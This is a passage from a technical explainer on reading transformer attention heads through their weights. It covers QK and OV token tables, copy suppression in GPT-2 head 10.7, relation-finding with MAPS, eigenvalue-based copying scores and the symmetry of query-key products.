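| Standard attention | One matrix per head | One matrix per head |
| RoPE on all coordinates | One matrix per offset, built from $d_\text{head}$ fixed matrices | One matrix per head |
| RoPE on some coordinates | One matrix for the unrotated part, plus one per offset for the rest | One matrix per head |
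| Query-key normalisation within each head | One matrix, plus a scalar for each query and key that requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately | One matrix per head |
| Query-key normalisation across a layer | The same, but the scalars depend on every head in the layer | One matrix per head |
| Grouped-query attention | One matrix per query head, with a source side common to the group | One matrix per query head, with a source side common to the group |
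| Multi-head latent attention | One matrix for content, plus one per offset for the rotary part | One matrix per head, with a scalar per source if the model normalises the latent vector |
| RoPE with rotary value embeddings | One matrix per offset | One matrix per offset |

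## Reading the products as tables of tokens

The entries of a QK or OV product refer to directions in the residual stream, which mean little to a reader. Multiplying the product by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table whose rows and columns are tokens, and many of its entries correspond to recognisable patterns of language. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, these tables describe almost everything the heads do. In deeper models they are approximations, and are much more accurate for some heads than for others.

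### The two tables

Represent each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying by $W_E$ picks out its embedding. If a head receives only embeddings, two tables describe it:

$$
T_{QK} = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E, \qquad T_{OV} = W_U W_{OV} W_E .
$$

The entry in row $d$, column $s$ of $T_{QK}$ is the attention score of source token $s$ for destination token $d$. Column $s$ of $T_{OV}$ lists what the head adds to the logit of each possible next token when it puts all its attention on $s$.

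Elhage and colleagues used these tables to write out a one-layer, attention-only model completely. With normalisation and position set aside, and $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, the logits at that position are

$$
W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, T^h_{OV}\, t_j .
$$

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The remaining terms come from the heads, where an entry of $T_{QK}$ and an entry of $T_{OV}$ with the same source combine into a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "source … destination, next token". In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep", which raises the logit of "mind".

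To see this in the small head from the earlier sections, give it a vocabulary with the embeddings $(1,0,1)$ for "keep", $(1,1,0)$ for "in" and $(0,1,1)$ for "at". Its QK table is:

| Destination | Source "keep" | Source "in" | Source "at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "in" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "at" | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the "keep" column of the head's OV table has 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". If the text is "keep in", the destination "in" puts a weight of 0.20 on "keep", which adds 0.59 to "mind" and 0.39 to "bay". If the text is "keep at", the weight is 0.33, and the additions are 0.99 and 0.66. The destination changes the size of both additions, but "mind" gets more than "bay" either way.

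A head's effect through a source token is the product of one factor that depends on the source and destination and another that depends on the source and next token, so a single head cannot treat a combination of all three specially. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head supporting both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They call these side effects bugs and often found them in their models' tables. The direct path from embedding to unembedding could lower "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier.

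### What one-layer models contain

In the tiny models that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2021, most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying. Attending to a token raised that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens, while the QK table directed attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Ten of the twelve heads in one model were copying, according to a summary based on eigenvalues.

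Some heads copied words that the tokeniser splits differently depending on whether a space precedes them. A name such as "Ralph" is often a single token with a space before it but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. These heads attended from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph". Other large entries take outside knowledge to interpret. For example, "Israel … K" raised the logit of "nes", as in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. A few heads attended mainly by position, for instance to the current or the previous token, which a table of tokens does not capture.

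Elhage and colleagues compare this understanding to having the weights of a giant linear regression. No part of the algorithm is still mysterious, but nobody can keep billions of entries in mind. A single entry can also be misleading. It may be zero where one would expect a large number because another head already does that job.

### Finding and comparing large entries

With the factored form, one can search a table without storing all of it. One multiplies a block of 1,000 queries by all the keys, saves the largest few entries in each row, and discards the block before computing the next. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each block takes 200 megabytes in 32-bit precision.

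The difficulty is deciding what counts as large. Softmax works along the rows of $T_{QK}$, so a constant common to a whole row has no effect, just as the key bias has none. Adding 10 to the "in" row of the small head's table would give it the three largest entries in the table, yet "in" would still put a weight of 0.20 on "keep". Constants like this arise in real models. If $m$ is the mean of all the token embeddings, each source embedding is $m$ plus a remainder, and the score contains the term

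$$
x_d^\top W_{QK}\, m ,
$$

which is the same for every source. A whole row can therefore hold large numbers without expressing any preference.

Subtracting each row's mean removes the constant, but a mean over the vocabulary counts rare tokens as heavily as common ones, while a source competes only with the other tokens in its text. Dividing each row by its spread would hide the difference between a destination that attends sharply and one that attends diffusely. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise. Their examples fix a source and list the destinations with the largest scores. This compares entries from different rows, so the lists are best treated as candidates to check on text.

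Vector length also distorts the tables, because tokens with long embeddings tend to produce large entries whatever the head does. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use a different method to list tokens for each head, projecting unembedding vectors onto the directions that the head reads or writes. They first subtract the mean unembedding and scale each vector to length 1, because they found that normalising makes less interpretable tokens less prominent.

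### The first layer of GPT-2

In the first layer of a deep model, a head still receives only embeddings, so its QK table needs no guess about what earlier layers have written. In GPT-2, however, the input is a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, fold LayerNorm into the weights and expand the score into six terms:

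$$
\frac{e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b_Q^\top W_K e_j + b_Q^\top W_K p_j}{\sigma_j} .
$$

The first term is the token table, adjusted for LayerNorm. The last two are what the query bias adds to each source's attention score, split into a part from the source's token and a part from its position.

Kamoda and colleagues used this to study detokenisation, in which early layers are thought to reassemble words that the tokeniser has split. They fixed a second fragment as the destination and ranked all 50,257 tokens as sources by the first term. For "iens", the top two sources in head 7 of the first layer were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top sources included " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

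To score a whole head, they compared these rankings with counts of adjacent token pairs in OpenWebText. Their measure is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over destinations. It is 1 when every token that precedes the destination outranks every token that does not, and about 0.5 for a random ranking. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 11 scored 0.81, while head 1, whose scores are highest between identical tokens, scored 0.40. A head can also score well by favouring common tokens, since these precede almost everything, so the specific completions are stronger evidence of detokenisation.

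Reassembling a word also requires attending to nearby tokens. The bias term for position rises almost steadily with $j$, and the term that compares positions oscillates. After the softmax, their sum concentrates attention on the most recent tokens. Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction on real text at position 500. Head 7 behaved roughly as predicted, but head 1 did not. They attribute the mismatch to head 1's token term, which is large enough to outweigh position.

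The study explains how a head can find the other half of a split word, but not how the model avoids doing this for words that are already whole. The expansion also relies on GPT-2's learned position embeddings. Llama 3 and most other recent models use RoPE and have no query bias, so their position terms would look quite different.

### Passing embeddings through the first MLP

By layer 10, a token's vector contains the outputs of ten earlier layers, and its original embedding may be a poor guide to what the head receives. In GPT-2 small, this problem appears almost immediately. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) deleted the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output, and the loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Earlier studies had also found that later components often depend more on the first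 MLP's output than on the embedding. One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which limits how freely it can use the embedding.

The correction is to replace each embedding with the output of the first MLP for that token alone:

$$
T_{OV} = W_U W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E),
$$

where $\text{MLP}_0$ acts on one column at a time, including the LayerNorm before it, and skips the first attention layer so that no information comes in from other tokens. McDougall and colleagues call the result the effective embedding. The MLP is nonlinear, so the table is no longer a plain product of weight matrices. It still requires no text, and one can still store it in factored form, because $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ is a matrix of the same shape as $W_E$.

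The correction is a rule of thumb. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used it for five of the six models they studied but got better results without it in Llama 3.1 70B. The correction also cannot apply to heads in the first layer, which run before the first MLP.

### Searching heads for known relations

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2023) applied the token-table idea to GPT-2, a full model with MLP layers. According to Elhelo and Geva, the method multiplies a head's weight product by the embedding matrix on both sides and selects the highest-scoring token pairs. When a model's embedding and unembedding differ, it is more faithful to use the unembedding on the output side, as Elhage and colleagues did. Kamoda and colleagues note that Dar and colleagues ignored LayerNorm.

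Elhelo and Geva criticise the reading of top pairs because long embeddings bias it and because the top entries may all come from a handful of source tokens. Their own method, MAPS, starts from a relation instead. For "country to capital", they collect pairs such as France and Paris in which both words are single tokens. A head's score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the top $k$ entries in the first token's column of $T_{OV}$:

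$$
\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top}_k(T_{OV}\, s)\,\right].
$$

Here $D_R$ is the set of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds. For most relations, $k$ is 25 in Llama 3.1 and 10 in the other models, with stricter values for copying. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%, which for Llama 3.1's 45 country–capital pairs means at least seven hits. To find heads that suppress a relation, one reverses the sign of the table.

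Ranking tokens within a column avoids some of the problems with raw entries, because neither the length of the source's vector nor the division by $\sigma$ can change the order. Constants can still change it, and MAPS leaves out the value bias, which adds the same vector to every column and may bring different tokens to the top.

The study covered 20 relations in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 XL. These models date from 2019 to 2024, so the head counts describe earlier generations. Trained weights clearly differed from random ones. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices with matching mean and spread. In the other five models, no random matrix passed.

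To compare the scores with behaviour, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about France" and checked which tokens each head's actual output promoted at the last position. They correlated the resulting behavioural score with the original score across all the heads in a model. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital, but 0.36 for word to last letter and 0.45 for occupation to workplace. Only three of the model's 1,024 heads passed the threshold for copying names, so a few strong heads probably account for much of the 0.95 correlation. The correlations generally persisted when the source word was several tokens long.

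A second test removed the top-scoring heads, up to 150 of them in most models, and measured accuracy on questions that require the relation. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy with all heads | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks: before → after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
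| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

The last column matters most because it shows how removing the same heads affects different questions. Removing the heads for capitals mainly affects questions about capitals, but the heads removed for comparatives are clearly used for other questions too. Accuracy often fell less in the Llama 3.1 models, though for 9 of 11 relations the drop was still larger than in both comparisons.

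MAPS also found every head that earlier studies had identified as copying names or producing capitals in GPT-2 small and medium, plus 25 more heads in the small model and 46 in the medium one. Because the method ignores $W_{QK}$, it can't show when, or whether, these extra heads attend to a relevant word. In the Llama models, heads in the same group often implemented the same relations, perhaps partly because grouped-query attention makes them share a value matrix.

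A list of relations can leave out ones its compilers did not think of. Elhelo and Geva therefore also measured the ratio by which $W_{OV}$ lengthens or shrinks each token's vector, took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, and looked up the five strongest outputs for each. These pairs barely overlapped with the largest entries of the full table. They then used GPT-4o to look for a pattern in each head's pairs, and it found one in 62% of the heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head mapped periods of time to longer ones, from day to month and from month to year. In 80% of the cases sampled for human review, the reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed.

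The rate was 60% to 96% in middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the earliest and last ones. Early heads may prepare information for later layers in a form that does not correspond to output tokens. Token pairs also cannot express positions or idioms, so a head without a pattern in its table may still have a clear function.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

The most thorough single-head test of token tables used head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In a sample from the 5% of predictions where the head affected the output most, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression.

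If the description is right, each token should lower its own logit when the head attends to it, so the diagonal of the OV table should be strongly negative. Using effective embeddings, McDougall and colleagues found that 84.70% of tokens were among the ten most negative entries in their own columns. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

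The QK table needs a different row side, because the head responds to what the model is about to predict at the destination, not to the token already there. McDougall and colleagues therefore used unembedding vectors as the queries:

$$
W_U W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).
$$

The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72% of rows. This measure compares sources within a row, as softmax does, so it avoids the problem of comparing queries. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the head might merely have been matching identical tokens. Replacing the queries with effective embeddings made the diagonal stand out much less, which ruled this out.

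The tables show what the head could do. To measure how much of its actual effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else. For each source token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the destination, and replaced the other contributions with their averages. If $D_\text{kept}$ is the average KL divergence (a measure of how far the predictions move) after this edit, and $D_\text{mean}$ is the divergence when an average replaces the head's entire direct effect, the share explained is

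$$
1 - \frac{D_\text{kept}}{D_\text{mean}} = 76.9\% .
$$

Restricting the output alone gave 81.1%, and restricting the sources alone gave 95.2%. The sources that pass the filter keep their attention weights from the real run, so the 95.2% does not show that the QK table predicts where the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed attention using only the part of the query along each source token's unembedding, the share explained fell to 25%. Adding related tokens, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitting a scale and an offset for every vocabulary entry raised it to 61%. On the source side, reducing a token's vector to its effective embedding lowered its attention weight by a median of 0.09, in a sample where the average weight was 0.21. The table correctly identifies what the head looks for but leaves out much of what determines how strongly it attends.

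The 76.9% figure also depends on the measure. The share is 82% using the average change in loss and 45% using the average absolute change. Many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% when McDougall and colleagues applied the output or source restriction to them, though none matched head 10.7. A high percentage alone is therefore weak evidence of copy suppression, and the case for head 10.7 rests on the percentage together with the diagonal statistics and the examples.

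In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a rival account, that heads 10.7 and 11.10 specifically suppress false statements. They gave GPT-2 prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then ask for the fact. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by 10 raised the number of correct answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When the prompt stated the truth instead, the same change pushed accuracy below 70%. The heads suppress repetition whether the repeated word is true or false, as copy suppression predicts. The experiment amplified both heads together, far beyond their normal strength, so it supports the description of what they do but does not test the 76.9% figure.

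## Summarising a head by eigenvalues and symmetry

Token tables are too large to compare head by head, so researchers also reduce each product to a few numbers. Some of these numbers change a lot during training, but others are the same for almost every head, trained or untrained, because the shapes of the weight matrices determine them.

### The copying score

Copying appears as positive entries on the diagonal of the token table $T_{OV}$, but Elhage and colleagues wanted a summary that might also cover heads that copy a property of a word instead of the exact word. In models slightly larger than their one-layer ones, they often saw heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

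Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise a head. Suppose $T_{OV}\,v = \lambda v$. The vector $v$ is a weighted mixture of tokens, and attending to that mixture adds $\lambda$ times the same mixture to the logits. Its entries usually have both signs, so it describes two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words. If $\lambda$ is positive, each group roughly raises its own logits and lowers those of the other group. A negative $\lambda$ does the reverse. They also noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$, and they suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream.

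Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gives a formula that condenses the eigenvalues into one number:

$$
\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} .
$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, so their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. The eigenvalues can be computed quickly from the small reversed product described earlier.

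As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues used Ginibre matrices, which have independent Gaussian entries. Their eigenvalues are as often negative as positive, and many are complex. The OV tables of randomly initialised models had a similar eigenvalue distribution. By a rough calculation, the score of a random matrix should be close to zero. If we scale a $64 \times 64$ Ginibre matrix so that its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1 and their magnitudes add up to about 43, so the score has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

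In the one-layer model from the previous section, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive spectra, and their tables also suggested copying. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that many positive eigenvalues. But a high score does not guarantee that every token copies itself.

### A perfect score without perfect copying

Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$
T_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}.
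$$

The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. The copying score is therefore $3/3 = 1$, the maximum. But the top-left entry is −1, so attending to the first token lowers that token's logit.

This happens because the eigenvectors, $(3,2)$ and $(1,1)$, are only about 11 degrees apart. The first token is $(1,0) = (3,2) - 2\,(1,1)$. The head leaves $(3,2)$ unchanged and doubles $(1,1)$, which gives $(3,2) - 4\,(1,1) = (-1,-2)$. Doubling the subtracted part makes the first entry negative. In a symmetric matrix, positive eigenvalues would guarantee a positive diagonal, because the eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular and each diagonal entry is then a weighted average of the eigenvalues, but OV tables are generally not symmetric.

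The eigenvalues still determine the sum of every token's effect on its own logit, because that sum is the trace, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. A positive score therefore means the head copies on average over the vocabulary, with a rare token counting as much as "the". In the example, the second token's effect of 4 outweighs the first token's −1.

Elhage and colleagues considered two measures of copying more direct than the eigenvalues. The first is the diagonal entries, which tended strongly to be positive in their models. The second is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or is among the $k$ tokens whose logits it raises most. The top-$k$ version allows for variants with a different capital letter or a leading space. McDougall and colleagues used the second kind of measure with the sign reversed to check whether tokens suppress themselves in head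 10.7. Both measures agreed with the eigenvalues in the one-layer models, but Elhage and colleagues did not consider any of the three a fully robust definition of copying.

In the two-token example, the measures disagree. The copying score is 1, the maximum, and only one of the two diagonal entries is positive, but each token has the largest entry in its own column, because −1 is greater than −2. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so attending to the first token raises that token's probability by lowering the other logit even more than its own. If we add a third token that the head never affects, and all three start out equally likely, attending to the first token lowers its probability from 33% to 24%. The eigenvalues are now 1, 2 and 0, and the copying score is still 1.

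Because of the same property of softmax, adding a constant to a column of $T_{OV}$ changes no probabilities, but it can change the eigenvalues and therefore the copying score. Centring the unembedding removes these constants. In the two-token table, centring changes the eigenvalues from 1 and 2 to 1 and 0. A copying score is therefore most informative when it is computed from a centred table and reported with a top-$k$ count.

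### Eigenvalues in a two-head model

Adhikari applied these spectra to models trained only on indirect object identification, the task of giving the name that has appeared only once. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". Adhikari reduced the sentence to a start marker, two names, one of the names again and an end marker, after which the model has to give the other name. With six possible names and the two markers, the vocabulary had eight tokens. The models had no MLP layers or normalisation, and their residual stream had eight dimensions.

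With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads of dimension 4, it always answered correctly. The first head's OV eigenvalues are consistent with copying. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari concludes that the first head adds the two names together, while the second adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one.

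Adhikari supports this with a separate measurement, projecting each head's actual output onto directions for the two names. The first head's output aligned best with the sum of these directions and the second head's with their difference, though the second also had some component along the sum. The OV spectra are consistent with this division of labour but could not have established it, because a mixture of positive and negative eigenvalues does not show which name a head favours.

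The QK spectra are much weaker evidence. The same formula, applied to the QK token tables, gives −0.06 for the first head and −0.65 for the second, whose largest eigenvalue is about −17.5. Adhikari interprets this as strong suppression. But the model was trained only on its prediction at the end marker, which in a one-layer model depends on only one row of the QK table, the one with the end marker as destination. The eigenvalues depend on all eight rows, including seven that had no effect on the training loss.

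The table also leaves out the position embeddings, although Adhikari's tests show that both heads rely on them. A two-head model trained without position embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy. With so few dimensions, large scores can also easily arise by chance. The score of a random $4 \times 4$ matrix has a standard deviation of roughly a third, so −0.65 is not exceptional. With only eight tokens, we would learn more from reading the relevant row directly than from its contribution to a spectrum.

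### Mutual and one-way attention

For $W_{QK}$, a more natural question than its eigenvalues is what happens to the score when destination and source change places. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$
W_{QK} = S + N, \qquad S = \tfrac12\left(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\right), \qquad N = \tfrac12\left(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top\right).
$$

Swapping the two vectors leaves the contribution of the symmetric part $S$ unchanged, since $x^\top S\, y = y^\top S\, x$, but reverses the sign of the contribution of the antisymmetric part $N$. The symmetric part therefore describes mutual attraction or repulsion. The antisymmetric part describes a one-way preference, such as when verbs attend to their subjects but not the reverse. It contributes nothing to a vector's score with itself, because $x^\top N x = 0$.

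In the small head from the earlier sections, the destination $(1,1,0)$ gives the source $(1,0,1)$ a score of 1, and swapping the two vectors gives a score of 2. The symmetric part contributes 1.5 to both scores, and the antisymmetric part contributes −0.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. In a model that predicts the next token, only the later position can attend to the earlier one, so the second score matters only when similar vectors occur in the opposite order.

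### How the training objective affects symmetry

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) predict that the balance between the two parts depends on how a model learns. BERT and similar models learn bidirectionally, by predicting hidden tokens from the tokens on both sides. GPT-2 and most current chat models learn autoregressively, by predicting each token from earlier ones.

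The argument starts from the gradient. When the model uses token $j$ to help predict token $i$, training adds approximately $\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top$ to the QK product, where $\beta_{ij}$ is a number that depends on the prediction error. In bidirectional training, $i$ can also help predict $j$, so the pair contributes

$$
\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top + \beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^\top .
$$

This is symmetric if the two coefficients are equal. In autoregressive training, only one of the terms occurs.

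This argument approximates a real model in several ways. Saponati and colleagues assume that the two coefficients are similar and leave out the softmax. They estimate that with the usual masking rates, only about 25% of updates have the symmetric form, because the model has to predict both tokens of a pair. Training also changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ instead of their product. This multiplies each update by $W_Q^\top W_Q$ on the left or $W_K^\top W_K$ on the right, which can break its symmetry.

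For autoregressive training, they predict that a few columns of $W_{QK}$ will become unusually large, so a few coordinates of the source vector will strongly influence scores. The proof assumes that most tokens serve as context more often than as targets. This can hold for most of the vocabulary, but not on average over all occurrences, because every pair has exactly one context token and one target.

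To test the predictions, they defined two scores. With $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ for the Frobenius norm, the symmetry score is

$$
s = \frac{\lVert S\rVert_F^2 - \lVert N\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F^2},
$$

which is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts its stated range.) The small head scores 0.83. The directionality score adds up the lengths of unusually long rows, subtracts those of unusually long columns, and divides by the total. It is negative when columns dominate.

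Here are some of the medians over layers that Saponati and colleagues report for public models:

| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Bidirectional | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | Bidirectional | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | Bidirectional | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | Bidirectional | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 small | Autoregressive | 0.15 | −0.58 |
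| GPT-2 XL | Autoregressive | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| Llama 2 13B | Autoregressive | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | Autoregressive | 0.00 | −0.65 and 0.01 (listed twice) |
| Mistral 7B | Autoregressive | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The symmetry result is fairly convincing. BERT-base and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers and heads and both use learned position embeddings, yet their symmetry scores are far apart. ModernBERT fits the result less well, since its symmetry score is about the same as Llama 2 13B's. It uses RoPE, as do the Llama and Mistral models, and for these models $W_Q^\top W_K$ gives the attention scores only at distance 0. Position encoding may therefore explain some of the variation in the table.

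Saponati and colleagues also trained 12-layer models from scratch in both modes, which avoids this problem. Both scores started at zero. The bidirectional models became more symmetric on all three datasets, and the autoregressive ones developed more dominant columns.

Directionality is harder to interpret. BERT-tiny, a bidirectional model, has the most extreme value, and the two entries for Llama 3 8B are completely different. Unlike the symmetry score, directionality can also change under the rotations of the residual stream described earlier, so a strongly negative value describes one set of weights rather than the function they compute.

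Both scores describe layers, not individual heads, because Saponati and colleagues compute them from the sum of the QK products of all the heads in a layer. The model never uses this sum, since each head has its own softmax. If two heads with strongly one-way attention had QK products that were transposes of each other, their sum would be perfectly symmetric.

They then tried starting bidirectional models with $W_K = W_Q$, which makes every QK product symmetric. Four-layer models reached the final loss of ordinary models in 26% to 73% fewer epochs, depending on the dataset. For 12-layer models, the reduction was 35% on Red Pajama, a collection of web text, and 20% on Wikipedia. On Jigsaw, a much smaller set of online comments, there was no reduction, and the final loss was slightly worse (1.430 against 1.419).

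The speed-up may come from the heads' initial preference for sources that resemble the destination, rather than from symmetry itself. The heads start with this preference when $W_K = W_Q$ because a vector's score with itself is then $\lVert W_Q x\rVert^2$, which is never negative. Initialising the heads with a symmetric matrix that has both positive and negative eigenvalues would distinguish the two explanations.

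### Equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues

Because $S$ is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, which makes its eigenvalues an attractive summary of a head. A vector along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue gives itself a negative score. Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues by magnitude were negative in one GPT-2 head, and suggested that they cause the head's self-suppressing behaviour.

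In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) counted the positive and negative eigenvalues of $S$ in 9,512 heads from 14 autoregressive models, including GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Mistral Small 24B. Every head had exactly $d_\text{head}$ of each, and the rest were zero. O'Desky proved that this holds whenever the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, taken together, are linearly independent, meaning that queries and keys read independent directions of the stream.

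The proof can be short. The antisymmetric part does not affect a vector's score with itself, so

$$
x^\top S\, x = x^\top W_{QK}\, x = (W_Q x)^\top (W_K x) = q^\top k .
$$

Because the rows are independent, we can choose $x$ to produce any query $q$ together with any key $k$. Choosing $k = q$ gives a $d_\text{head}$-dimensional space of vectors $x$ on which $x^\top S x = \lVert q\rVert^2$ is positive (except at zero), so $S$ has at least $d_\text{head}$ positive eigenvalues. Choosing $k = -q$ gives a space of the same dimension on which $x^\top S x$ is negative, so $S$ also has at least $d_\text{head}$ negative eigenvalues. Since $S$ is the sum of two matrices of rank at most $d_\text{head}$, it has at most $2d_\text{head}$ nonzero eigenvalues, so it has exactly $d_\text{head}$ of each sign.

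The smallest example has $d_\text{model} = 2$ and $d_\text{head} = 1$:

$$
W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad
W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad
W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad
S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The only nonzero eigenvalue of $W_{QK}$ is 1, but the eigenvalues of $S$ are about 1.21 and −0.21.

Random matrices satisfy the condition with probability 1 if $d_\text{model}$ is at least twice $d_\text{head}$, as it is in all these models. The GPT-2 head that Migliarini studied therefore has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. It almost certainly had the same counts before training, so having negative eigenvalues cannot explain what is special about it. RoPE does not change the counts, because rotating the queries keeps the rows independent.

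The condition fails when $W_K = W_Q$, as in the symmetric initialisation above, and $S$ then has no negative eigenvalues. But after almost any small change to $W_K$, $S$ has $d_\text{head}$ negative eigenvalues, even if they are tiny, so counting them can't be used to tell a nearly symmetric head from any other.

The same argument applies to an OV table, with $W_V W_E$ and $(W_U W_O)^\top$ as the two factors. It rules out a stricter definition of copying that would avoid the flaw in the eigenvalue score by requiring $v^\top T_{OV}\, v \ge 0$ for every mixture of tokens $v$, so that no mixture could suppress itself. Any head whose factors read independent directions would fail this requirement, including heads that copy almost every individual token.

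### Differences that come from training

The theorem fixes the signs of the eigenvalues but not their sizes, which change in training. O'Desky paired the largest positive eigenvalue of $S$ with the largest negative one, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. A head counted as balanced if the squared differences in magnitude within the pairs added up to at most 2% of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. Random heads are almost perfectly balanced. Of the trained heads, 28.5% were balanced, 57.4% had a stronger positive side, and 14.1% had a stronger negative side. The share with a stronger positive side varied widely between models, and was 79.2% in OPT-125M but only 36.8% in GPT-2 small. A stronger positive side suggests that a head favours sources similar to the destination, though this also depends on which vectors reach the head.

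Training also increases the share of the QK product's squared norm that belongs to $S$. For random weights, the expected share is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2 d_\text{model}}$, or just over half. In each of the 14 models, between 76% and 99% of heads were above this level. The tendency is therefore common, but these percentages don't measure how large it is. It is also unexplained, because all 14 models are autoregressive and Saponati and colleagues predict symmetry only for bidirectional training.

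Some of the other regularities may be weak evidence about training. Within each head, O'Desky sorted the magnitudes of the eigenvalues of $S$ and the singular values of $N$, and found median correlations of 0.986 to 0.997 between the two lists. Sorting makes both lists decrease, so even unrelated lists of similar shape would correlate strongly. O'Desky leaves open whether such patterns come from the design of the head, the optimiser or the data, and cautions that these measures do not by themselves identify what a head computes.

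Calculating a summary for random matrices of the same shape is a cheap way to find out how much of it the architecture determines:

| Summary | Value for random weights | What a trained value reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of positive and negative eigenvalues of $S$ | $d_\text{head}$ of each | Architecture |
| Relative size of the positive and negative eigenvalues of $S$ | Nearly equal | Training |
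| Share of the QK product's squared norm in $S$ | About half | Training, including the objective |
| Copying score of $T_{OV}$ | Near 0 | Training, averaged over the vocabulary |
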